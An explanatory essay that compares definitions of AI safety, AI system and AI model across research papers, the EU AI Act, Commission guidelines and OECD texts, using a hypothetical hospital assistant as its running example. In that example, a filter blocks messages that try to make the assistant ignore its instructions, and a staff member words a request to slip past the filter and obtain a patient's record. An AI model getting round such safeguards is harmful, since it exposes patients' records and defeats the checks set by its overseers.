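# Defining AI safety: what counts as an AI system, an AI pipeline and a safety property

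## Why does it matter how AI safety is defined?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. It took shape under that name in the 2010s and now includes laboratory work on how AI behaves, the tests companies run before releasing a product, and proposals for new laws. Most people in the field would accept this description, but they disagree about which harms count, which kinds of AI count, and whether it matters if someone intended the harm.

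Recent definitions of AI safety differ widely. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), the safety engineer Ibrahim Habli defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats it as a property of the AI system, which has to avoid unintended harm when nobody is attacking it. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva uses a narrower definition, which covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva took this definition from the safety frameworks of the leading AI developers to measure what it leaves out.

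Suppose one team studies why a driverless car misreads a road sign in fog, while another studies how an attacker might get a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The fog study is AI safety under the definitions given by Habli and *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, but Silva's scheme files such work under reliability. The chatbot study fits the developers' definition, in which misuse of a capable model is central. Habli, however, treats malicious harm as a security event, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* limits safety to unintended harm.

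Under Silva's scheme, a study of a program that sorts job applications and marks down women belongs to AI ethics. Habli (2024) first proposed his definition in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, where he wanted AI safety to consider everything from social bias to physical accidents. The 2025 version keeps the definition word for word but now leaves open whether bias belongs to AI safety or to the wider subject of responsible AI.

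*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets its scope by type of system. The agenda, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, deals with technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. It therefore covers a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user but not a driverless car that hits a pedestrian.

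### What turns on the choice

The definition of a field affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult, as the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). In their example, two papers report similar experiments on today's models, but only one argues that the results will apply to more dangerous future systems. If AI safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that paper qualifies, and the people most likely to write it already share the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and they want funders to accept work that makes no claim about catastrophe. They base their case on how disciplines work and give no data on how many grants have been refused.

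Silva argues that the developers' frameworks influence research through testing. The frameworks list capabilities that oblige a company to act, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. Engineers then build evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) for the items on the list, and those evaluations shape which research gets funded and published. Most of the frameworks contain no such trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination in some form. The last step of the argument, from evaluations to funding and publication, is the least well supported. Silva counted conference papers, not grants, and only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which is fewer than one would expect if the frameworks steered research as firmly as Silva suggests.

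The definition of AI safety also affects the advice governments receive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for policymakers, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The new one drops all four subjects and narrows its focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that uncertainty is high at the frontier and that a United Nations panel is to deal with the broader concerns. Even so, a minister who reads the report to learn what is known about AI safety will find a chapter on jobs but none on bias.

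For companies, the definition of AI safety affects which rules their products have to meet. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares two American texts, the White House's voluntary Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the California bill SB 1047, which make different claims about what a safe AI model is. A model could satisfy the bill but fall short of the Blueprint's principle that systems be safe and effective, or follow the Blueprint and still cause the critical harm the bill addressed.

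Government safety institutes have to choose as well, since they cannot test everything. The American institute, in a statement that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, gave its purpose as understanding and mitigating the risks of "advanced AI". On a plain reading, that puts a new language model on the test bench and leaves off a ten-year-old scoring program in a benefits office, however many people the program hurts. (The British institute has since replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.)

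### The basic vocabulary

Nine terms recur in these disputes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The trained component that turns inputs into outputs | A neural network that takes a camera image and names the road sign in it |
| AI system | One or more models together with the parts that make them usable | The network plus the car's cameras, maps, brakes and display |
| Harm | The damage itself | A pedestrian's broken leg |
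| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | The car misreads a "slow down" sign in fog |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | One serious crash in every million foggy journeys |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended | The car fails to slow down and hits the pedestrian |
| Misuse | Harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about | A fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of scam emails |
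| Alignment | Making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend | Training a chatbot to correct a user's false belief instead of flattering it |
| Robustness | Holding up when inputs change or someone tampers with them | The car still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it |

These meanings are common, but authors differ over several of them, most widely over harm. According to Habli, engineers who work on the safety of whole systems traditionally took harm to mean physical damage to people and then to property, and only more recently added harm to psychological health and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) report growing pressure from governments and researchers to also include systemic harms, which AI systems can reinforce and reproduce.

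*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond from a workshop at Northwestern University, sorts harms by who suffers them. An automated system that fires one employee by mistake harms a person, a hiring system that learns to reject women harms a group, and a recommendation system that radicalises part of the population harms society. These categories can overlap as a product spreads. If one teenager feels worse about her body after an evening on social media, the harm is small, but the workshop's participants considered the same harm catastrophic once a system reached millions of users a day.

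Definitions of "hazard" differ. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which comes from the safety assurance tradition, separates the hazard, a potential source of harm, from the hazardous event, which can cause that harm. The difference seldom causes trouble for cars, because engineers broadly know what to look for, but for the most capable general-purpose AI systems it is unclear which events should count. A badly specified goal is an accepted example of a hazard, yet *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether it counts only when the system is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming.

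The word "misuse" applies only where the person means to do wrong. A surgeon who makes an incision intends physical harm, but Habli points out that the expected benefit to the patient may justify it.

### Three jobs for a definition

Some of the disagreement arises because people want different things from a definition. A dictionary reports how people use a word. A statute sets what the word means in that statute, so that a manufacturer can tell whether the rules apply. A philosopher or an engineer may think current usage is confused and propose a better concept. Authors have defined AI safety for each of these purposes, and they do not always say which one they have in mind.

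Reporting how people use the term "AI safety" is harder than it sounds. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show why by distinguishing the *manifest* concept, which people take themselves to be applying, from the *operative* concept, which governs how they actually apply the word. Many AI safety researchers will say that their field aims to prevent harm from AI, yet the field often treats work on bias or privacy as marginal or as a subject for other fields. An accurate report of what researchers profess would therefore differ from an accurate report of what they do.

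A definition that accurately describes how people use the word "safe" can still work badly in a law. Einarsson and colleagues list several things people might mean by calling an AI system safe: it causes no harm to humans, it does more good than harm, it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or it could do less harm in future. These are all recognisable uses of the word, but a statute has to pick one. If it didn't, the manufacturer of a driving system that killed half as many people as human drivers do could not know whether selling it was legal, because the system would be unsafe in the first sense and safe in the third.

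People can also make the opposite mistake of treating one document's scope as a description of what "AI safety" means. The Singapore agenda leaves out driverless cars because it is about general-purpose AI, which is a reasonable limit for one document. But it would be wrong to define "AI safety" that way, since safety engineers work on driverless cars and use the term for what they do. Bengio and colleagues guard against this reading with a note under their glossary that limits its definitions to the document's own usage.

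Proposed definitions have to meet a different standard again. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend what they call the Safety Conception, on which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They judge it by whether it explains what the accepted examples of safety research have in common and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm. Pointing out that the field does not currently behave this way would not count against the proposal, because that is their complaint. The Safety Conception would make a poor statute, however, because it sorts research projects by their aims, while a product regulator needs to sort products by features that an inspector can check.

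An author can consistently accept a definition for one purpose and reject it for another. Silva uses the developers' definition as a report of what "AI safety" means in practice, because it determines which risks trigger action inside companies, but rejects it as a proposal for what the term should mean, because it leaves out harm to Black people.

### A hospital assistant

Definitions are easier to judge against an example, such as a hypothetical hospital that gives its doctors an AI assistant. The assistant is built around a general-purpose language model, which could just as well write a poem or computer code. The hospital has added an input filter, a patient database and an output filter, and every answer goes to a clinician who can override it.

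A doctor on the ward asks the assistant which antibiotic the patient in bed 12 should have, and at what dose. The input filter checks the message first and blocks it if it is unrelated to patient care or tries to get the assistant to ignore its instructions. The assistant then fetches the patient's record from the database, including her weight, allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The model receives the question and the record and drafts an answer. The output filter checks the draft for problems such as doses above a fixed maximum or another patient's details, and holds back anything that fails. The doctor sees what remains on her screen and can follow it, change it or ignore it.

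An outside developer trained the model on a vast quantity of text, most of it unrelated to medicine, and the hospital cannot inspect that text. Habli notes that organisations which deploy general-purpose AI often have too little access to the model and its data to assess accurately how likely the model is to cause harm.

For example, the draft could recommend a dangerous dose, perhaps because the training text included a drug company's promotional material, which Habli mentions as a source of bad medication advice. The dose is below the output filter's general maximum, so the filter lets it through, but it is too high for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The doctor is at the end of a double shift and accepts it.

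A staff member could also use the assistant to harm a patient. He could get a request past the input filter by wording it to look like routine care, obtain the record of someone he is not treating, and then blackmail the patient. The output filter would not block the answer, because it concerns only the patient he named.

The assistant could also spend years giving some patients worse advice than others. Silva cites research on a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for care, and a language model could pick up a similar pattern from its training text. Neither filter has a rule against this, and a clinician who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing it because each recommendation looks defensible on its own.

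## What counts as an AI system?

The hospital's assistant counts as an AI system under almost any definition. Definitions differ on whether the hospital's plainer software also counts, such as the ward thermostat and a program that checks prescriptions against rules written by pharmacists. The question matters most in the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that make or use "AI systems". Most of the Act does not apply to a tool outside that term, as Data Protection Report explains in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act's definition attracted a lot of lobbying.

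### From a textbook to a statute

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced most legal and standards definitions of an AI system to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and from there to a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents.

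Russell and Norvig describe AI in terms of agents. An agent perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, and its "agent function" is the mathematical rule that maps everything it has perceived so far to an action. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a dirt sensor, wheels and a suction motor, and its agent function gives the next action for every possible history of sensor readings. A thermostat also fits this description. This breadth was not a problem for their textbook, because they offered the agent as a way of analysing systems and did not mean it to separate AI from everything else.

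An OECD expert group adapted the idea in 2018. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* gives the group's description of an AI system, which has sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that turns data into recommendations, predictions or decisions. People can serve as the sensors or the actuators. One of the group's examples is a credit-scoring system, in which the program only calculates a score and cannot act on it. Sun and colleagues point out that the actuator has to be the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan.

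The OECD's member countries adopted a shorter text in May 2019. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The thermostat still qualifies on a literal reading, because a person sets the objective of 20 degrees and the device decides when to switch on the heating.

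In November 2023 the member countries revised the text, and the OECD gave a reason for each change.

| 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems acquire objectives that nobody programmed, as ChatGPT did in part by imitating human text |
| The system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Inputs, including rules and data, play an important part in how a system operates |
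| No mention of content | "content" joins the list of outputs | The text should clearly apply to generative AI |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Systems "operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, and readers could take the old wording to mean that a single system's autonomy goes up and down |

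The OECD also wanted its wording to align with laws being prepared elsewhere, including in the European Union and Japan. In March 2024 it published an explanatory memorandum, OECD (2024), which added technical background without changing the definition. According to Sun and colleagues, the memorandum deliberately doesn't address who is liable for what an AI system does. They see this as a difficulty because the AI Act borrows the OECD's concepts to assign legal duties.

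The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed techniques that would make software count as AI, including statistical approaches and search methods. The final Act dropped the list and adopted most of the OECD's 2023 wording, which the OECD had revised with the European draft in view. But the Act still describes systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD had just removed because it could be misread.

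### The seven elements of the EU definition

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system, in paraphrase, as a machine-based system that works with some independence from people, may keep learning after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. Companies mostly rely on the interpretation in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the Commission published in February and formally adopted on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

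The Commission divides the definition into seven elements, but says a system need not show all seven during both development and use.

The system must first be "machine-based", which all software is. The term also covers hardware, and the Commission would include quantum computers and even biological systems as long as they compute.

Second, the system must have some autonomy, but a little is enough. This requirement excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout. A system that needs someone to type in the input is still autonomous enough if it then produces the output by itself. A pocket calculator seems to pass, since the person who types 17 × 23 does not specify that the answer is 391.

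The third element, adaptiveness, does not exclude any system. The Act says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment, and the Commission reads "may" literally, so a model that stops learning once it is released can still be part of an AI system.

The fourth element is that the system has objectives, explicit or implicit. A developer might state an explicit objective as a quantity to minimise, while an implicit objective shows only in the system's behaviour or the assumptions behind it. It is hard to think of useful software without at least an implicit objective. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. The hospital assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately from a patient's record, while its intended purpose is to help doctors prescribe. The Act's heavier duties depend on the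 intended purpose.

The fifth element is inference, which does nearly all the sorting.

The sixth concerns outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The list is open, and plenty of ordinary software makes recommendations. The Commission says that AI systems can generally produce more nuanced outputs than other software, but this is a difference of degree and the Commission gives no threshold. Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Virtual environments include data flows and other software, so nearly every working program meets this condition.

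### What "infers" means

Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the AI Act, says that a key characteristic of AI systems is their capability to infer. It says that the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems" or systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". It names two types of techniques that allow a system to infer. Machine learning approaches learn from data how to achieve an objective, as when a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches infer from knowledge that people have encoded, such as facts and rules about diseases.

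The European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as mainly describing how developers build the system. The OECD had explained the same words as describing the system in use. In its explanation, a system infers when it computes an output by passing an input through a model, as an image-recognition network does when it turns pixels into the label "cat". Suppose a nurse writes a decision tree by hand to sort patients by urgency. Under the OECD's explanation, the tree arguably infers each time it sorts a patient, because the OECD counts decision trees as models. The Commission's reading seems to exclude the tree, because a person wrote all of it.

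A test based on how developers build a system separates learned software from hand-written software fairly clearly, but it covers more software than the Commission wanted because many simple statistical methods also learn from data. The Commission therefore added four groups of software that "may" fall outside the definition, even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner".

One group consists of systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods. The Commission treats a weather service's conventional physics simulation as ordinary software even if it uses machine learning to approximate how clouds behave. It does the same for a satellite operator's system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. It reasons that the learned part makes a computation more efficient but does not intelligently adjust how the system makes decisions.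 The Commission adds that many years of settled use can be a sign that a system does no more than "basic data processing".

The Commission excludes basic data processing, such as databases, standard spreadsheets and software that draws sales charts, because these follow fixed instructions or only present data. It also excludes "classical heuristics", rules of thumb that find a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long, because they apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. The last excluded group is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. The Commission concedes that such a system may technically count as machine learning but excludes it because a basic statistical rule can match its performance.

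These reasons are not very consistent. The satellite operator's software falls outside the definition because of what the learned part is for, the temperature forecast because of how well it performs, and other software because it is old. Age is an especially odd criterion, because the Commission's standard example of an AI system is a spam filter that learns from labelled emails, and such filters have been in use for more than twenty years.

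### Five cases

A basic electronic thermostat follows a single rule, switching on the heating if the room is below 20 degrees. It works unattended, pursues an objective, makes a decision and changes a physical environment. It fails only the inference requirement, because an engineer wrote the rule. The Commission does not discuss thermostats, but recital 12's exclusion of rules defined solely by people fits the basic thermostat well. A thermostat that learns when a family comes home is harder to place. It derives a heating schedule from data, as machine learning systems do, but if it simply averages the family's past arrival times, it resembles the excluded temperature forecast. The Commission does not say how much more than an average a device must compute to count as an AI system.

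A **rule-based expert system** applies knowledge that specialists supplied. Suppose doctors give a program two rules: a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, and a patient who may have meningitis needs a lumbar puncture. The program can combine the rules to recommend a lumbar puncture for a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, although no doctor wrote a rule linking those symptoms directly to the procedure. The European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems because they reason from encoded knowledge. But people wrote all their rules, so the exclusion in recital 12 also seems to apply.

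The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the program combines rules to reach new conclusions or only carries out instructions one at a time. By this test, the hospital's prescription checker would be ordinary software if it compared each dose with a fixed maximum, and probably an AI system if it chained facts about kidneys, allergies and other drugs into a recommendation. The Commission hints at this distinction when it mentions "deductive or inductive engines", but never states it as a test. It also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them non-AI.

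The **linear-regression credit score** is the most troublesome case. Linear regression predicts a quantity by adding up weighted factors. A bank's formula might be:

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands of euros) − 40 × (missed payments)

An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed two payments scores 600 + 60 − 80 = 580, so a bank that requires 600 turns her down. If a credit manager chose the weights 2 and 40 from experience, a person defined the rules and the formula is not an AI system. More likely, the bank fitted the weights to thousands of past loans, choosing the values that minimized the formula's errors. The weights then come from data, which is what recital 12 means by machine learning. The OECD lists linear regression among machine learning techniques and uses credit scoring as an example of an AI system.

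The European Commission, however, names "linear or logistic regression methods" in its exclusion for mathematical optimisation. This could exclude regression itself, or only systems that speed regression up. The Commission's reasoning is about making computations more efficient, which has little to do with deciding who gets a loan. But banks have used regression in a settled way for decades, and the Commission treats such use as a sign of basic data processing. Either reading can be argued, so a cautious bank would assume that its credit score counts as an AI system.

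The Commission says that a **chess program that uses classical search** falls outside the definition because it needs no prior learning from data. Such a program uses the minimax algorithm. It looks several moves ahead, values each resulting position with a formula that programmers wrote, and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If move A leads to positions worth +3 or −1 depending on the reply, and move B to positions worth +1 or 0, the program plays B, because its worst outcome is 0 and not −1.

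That cannot be the whole reason, since expert systems do not learn from data either and the Commission counts them as AI systems. Its own list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques also includes "search and optimisation methods", and minimax is a search method. A software update can also end the exclusion. In 2020 Stockfish, a leading free chess program, started using a neural network to evaluate positions. On the Commission's reasoning, that update would have turned it into an AI system, even though a person playing against it would have noticed little difference. The same change could happen in software that schedules surgery, where the classification matters more than it does in chess.

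The **hospital assistant** clearly meets the definition. The Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next piece of text as an example of machine learning, and the assistant produces both content and recommendations. The database and the filter with its fixed maximum dose would not be AI systems by themselves, but they are still part of the larger system. The clinician can override an answer, but the assistant still qualifies because it drafts the answer without her.

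It remains unclear whether the assistant is "high-risk", the category that brings duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside body to check it. Or it can serve one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment or border control, unless it poses no significant risk. An assistant that recommends doses might qualify in the first way if it counts as a medical device. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove high-risk status and linked AI systems that jointly influence a decision count as one, so the hospital could not avoid that status by pointing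 to the clinician or by splitting the assistant into parts.

### Does a rough test matter?

Lawyers and computer scientists have criticised the inference test for this kind of uncertainty. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI systems?* that the test remains vague and ambiguous when applied to real examples. The law firm Matheson similarly complains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* that, even with the guidelines, businesses still cannot tell when a system crosses from basic computation into AI.

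The usual reply is that the definition only determines which systems the Act covers, and that the duties depend on risk. The European Commission itself says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. If the definition includes a learning thermostat, the manufacturer should have few or no duties, because heating a living room is not a high-risk use.

This reply is slightly too generous to the Act, because Article 4 required everyone who provides or deploys any AI system to ensure that their staff understood AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and softened that duty to taking measures that support staff's understanding, but the duty still applies whatever the system's risk. The burden is light, though, so the reply is still a good answer to the complaint that the definition covers too much.

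This does not answer the opposite complaint, that the definition is too narrow. The Act's risk rules apply only to systems that meet the definition, however much harm other systems do. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a sensitive use. If regression is not AI, a bank using regression and a bank using a neural network could refuse the same applicant for the same reasons, but only the second would have to meet the high-risk duties. The applicant would still have rights against the first bank under data protection and consumer law, which the Act leaves in place, but the bank would have an incentive to choose its method for legal reasons. Sometimes that would be a good outcome, since a regression formula is easier to inspect, but it is a strange result for a law intended to regulate by risk.

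The exclusions also save companies little work, because most uses of an average-temperature forecast or a sales prediction would carry almost no duties even if the software counted as AI. The Commission could have counted every system that learns from data as AI and left the risk categories to filter out the harmless ones. Companies would have found it absurd to call so many spreadsheets AI, but they would not have had to argue over how simple a statistical method must be to be excluded.

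### What changed in 2026

The July 2026 amendments did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Legislators did rewrite the definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Union explains in the recitals that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk, and that software solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not have a safety function. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

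The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, do not replace the earlier guidelines. They confirm that software must first qualify as an AI system before its risk is considered, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems will now apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This gives a bank more time to work out whether its credit-scoring software is an AI system, but the draft does not make the answer any clearer.

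The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 3(1), but it may do so in a Bulgarian case that MLex reported in *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The national court asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters. To say yes, the judges would almost certainly have to decide that the software is an AI system. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it is not one if it only applies the laws of motion to the expert's measurements.

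*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) discusses two pending cases, C-806/24 and C-245/25. Both rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis yet.

### Definitions that work differently

Several definitions outside the EU do not include an inference test. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. It refers to the OECD's 2019 work, in which people also set the objectives. Sun and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards agency, adapted its definition from both the ISO/IEC and OECD texts.

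American statutes contain more than one definition. In a defence act for 2019, Congress listed several alternatives. A system could qualify by learning from experience, by performing tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or by being designed to act rationally. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is closer to the OECD's definition but adds that AI systems turn what they perceive into models "in an automated manner", whereas the OECD's expert group had allowed people to build the models by hand. The 2020 definition therefore seems to cover the bank's regression, whose weights a computer calculated, but may not cover an expert system.

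President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, used a much broader definition that covered any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". Under that wording, an entire car, including its brakes, could count as an AI system because it has an AI voice assistant.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services define their scope by output. They apply to models and related technologies that can generate text, images, audio, video or other content, so they don't cover the credit score or the thermostat. The Canadian government defines an "automated decision system" by its role in decisions. The definition, as given in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", and it lists regression and rules-based systems as examples.

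| Definition | Autonomy | Learning | Human-set objectives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Varying levels | Not required | Required | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Varies between systems | Not required, but the system must infer | Not required | The same, plus content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Some | Not required, but the system must infer | Not required | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions and the like |
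| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Not mentioned | Not required | Required | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions and the like |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Not mentioned | Automated model-building | Required | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Text, images, audio, video and other content |
| Canada's "automated decision system" | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned | Anything that assists or replaces human judgement |

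Canada's approach handles the bank example best. It covers the applicant's score whether a neural network, a regression or a credit manager's hand-written formula produced it, because each helps to decide about her loan. But the definition is not specific to AI, and is not meant to be. It would also cover a plain spreadsheet that helps an official rank housing applications.

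## Where does an AI model end and an AI system begin?

The hospital's assistant contains a language model trained by an outside developer, and the EU AI Act gives the developer and the hospital different duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content. Whoever provides a high-risk system is responsible for its risk management and oversight. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, lawyers will want to know whether the fault lies in the model or in something the hospital added.

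Article 3 of the Act, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The hospital built and runs the assistant, so the hospital is probably both provider and deployer of the system, but not the provider of the model.

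These roles can change. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on chosen examples) may have created a new model. A company therefore has to know whether it has modified a system or a model to know its duties. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of the Act's non-discrimination rules, calls the relationship between model and system "legally unresolved". Recital 97 helps somewhat by explaining that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

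### How "model" changed its meaning

To fill this gap, Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers they found, and gathered documents by hand from governments, international bodies, standards agencies and campaign groups. They traced most definitions of an AI system back to the OECD.

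Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. The count is rough, because it includes some definitions twice and the academic search covered only papers in English. Still, the gap is wide, and they attribute it to policymakers' long focus on systems. Some legislators have also used one term for the other. A 2025 California law on large AI developers defines an "artificial intelligence model" in almost the same words as the OECD's definition of an AI system.

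The meaning of "model" has also shifted. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a model is a program's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot with such a model could predict that milk in a closed fridge will spoil, and another part of its program would decide whether to throw the milk away. The OECD's expert group kept this distinction in 2019, when it described a model as a representation of the system's environment, separate from the "operational logic" that produces the outputs.

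In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model" to keep its framework simple. By 2024 it was describing a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences. Sun and colleagues think the OECD widened the term partly to include model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take without learning to predict what the action will do. Such a program has no model in the older sense. Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of a model in the 2024 memorandum, including the older one.

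Language models show why the older meaning of "model", a representation of something, no longer fits. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to predict text, which made it a model of that text in that older sense. Fine-tuning then makes such a network less offensive than the text it learned from, and therefore a less accurate representation of it, but nobody says it has become less of a model. Sun and colleagues conclude that people in the industry now use the word for the part that does the reasoning, whatever it may represent. Their argument is good because it rests on how developers talk.

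### Two pairs of definitions

Sun and colleagues propose two definitions of each term, a conceptual one that explains what the term means and an operational one that lets a non-specialist apply it.

| | Conceptual definition | Operational definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | A computational construct that infers outputs from inputs and is, or is meant to be, the reasoning or knowledge core of an AI system | Trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the computational specification needed to run inference with them |
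| AI system | A machine-based system that makes inferences from inputs it gets from physical or virtual environments, and whose outputs influence such environments | One or more AI models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, any additional components, and the configuration that connects them all |

The conceptual definitions also cover older programs that reason from hand-written rules. The operational definitions cover only neural networks, which Sun and colleagues consider most in need of regulation.

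Sun and colleagues derived their operational test for a model from three conditions in the OECD's 2024 description: the part must be a core component of the system, its parameters must change while developers build it, and they must usually stay fixed after release. They then shortened these to two. A part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

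Architecture fails this test, because a person designs it and training does not change it. Sun and colleagues include it anyway, because parameters cannot produce anything without it. In the bank's credit formula, for example, the numbers 2 and −40 are useless until someone specifies that 2 multiplies income and −40 multiplies missed payments.

| Part of a language-model product | Where it belongs | Why |
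|---|---|---|
| Weights, which make up most of the parameters | Model | Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed afterwards |
| Architecture | Model | The weights cannot be used without it |
| Fine-tuning adapter, a small set of added weights | Model | It consists of trained parameters and does not work alone |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | System | It is text, not trained parameters |
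| Retrieval database | System, if it is built into the product | It holds data that the model consults |
| Temperature, which controls how random the wording is | System | It is a setting that someone can change after release |
| Filter with hand-written rules | System | It has no trained parameters |
| Filter that learned from examples | Unclear | It has trained parameters but does a separate job |
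| Tools, such as a web browser or an ordering program | Unclear | They may be part of the system or part of its surroundings |
| User's question | Neither | It is an input that passes through |
| Activations, the intermediate results of a calculation | Neither | They do not last beyond the calculation |

Fine-tuning adapters are a hard case because they can come as a separate file from a different company. An adapter's developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, which adjust what the original weights do. Sun and colleagues count the two sets as one model because they produce a single inference together and the adapter is useless by itself. They also count a "mixture of experts" as one model, which is a network divided into specialised parts, with a router that chooses which of them to use.

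By the same reasoning, a voice translator contains several models. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in guidance that Sun and colleagues quote, describes a translator that uses one model to turn speech into text, a second to translate the text and a third to turn the translation into speech. Each model could be used in another product.

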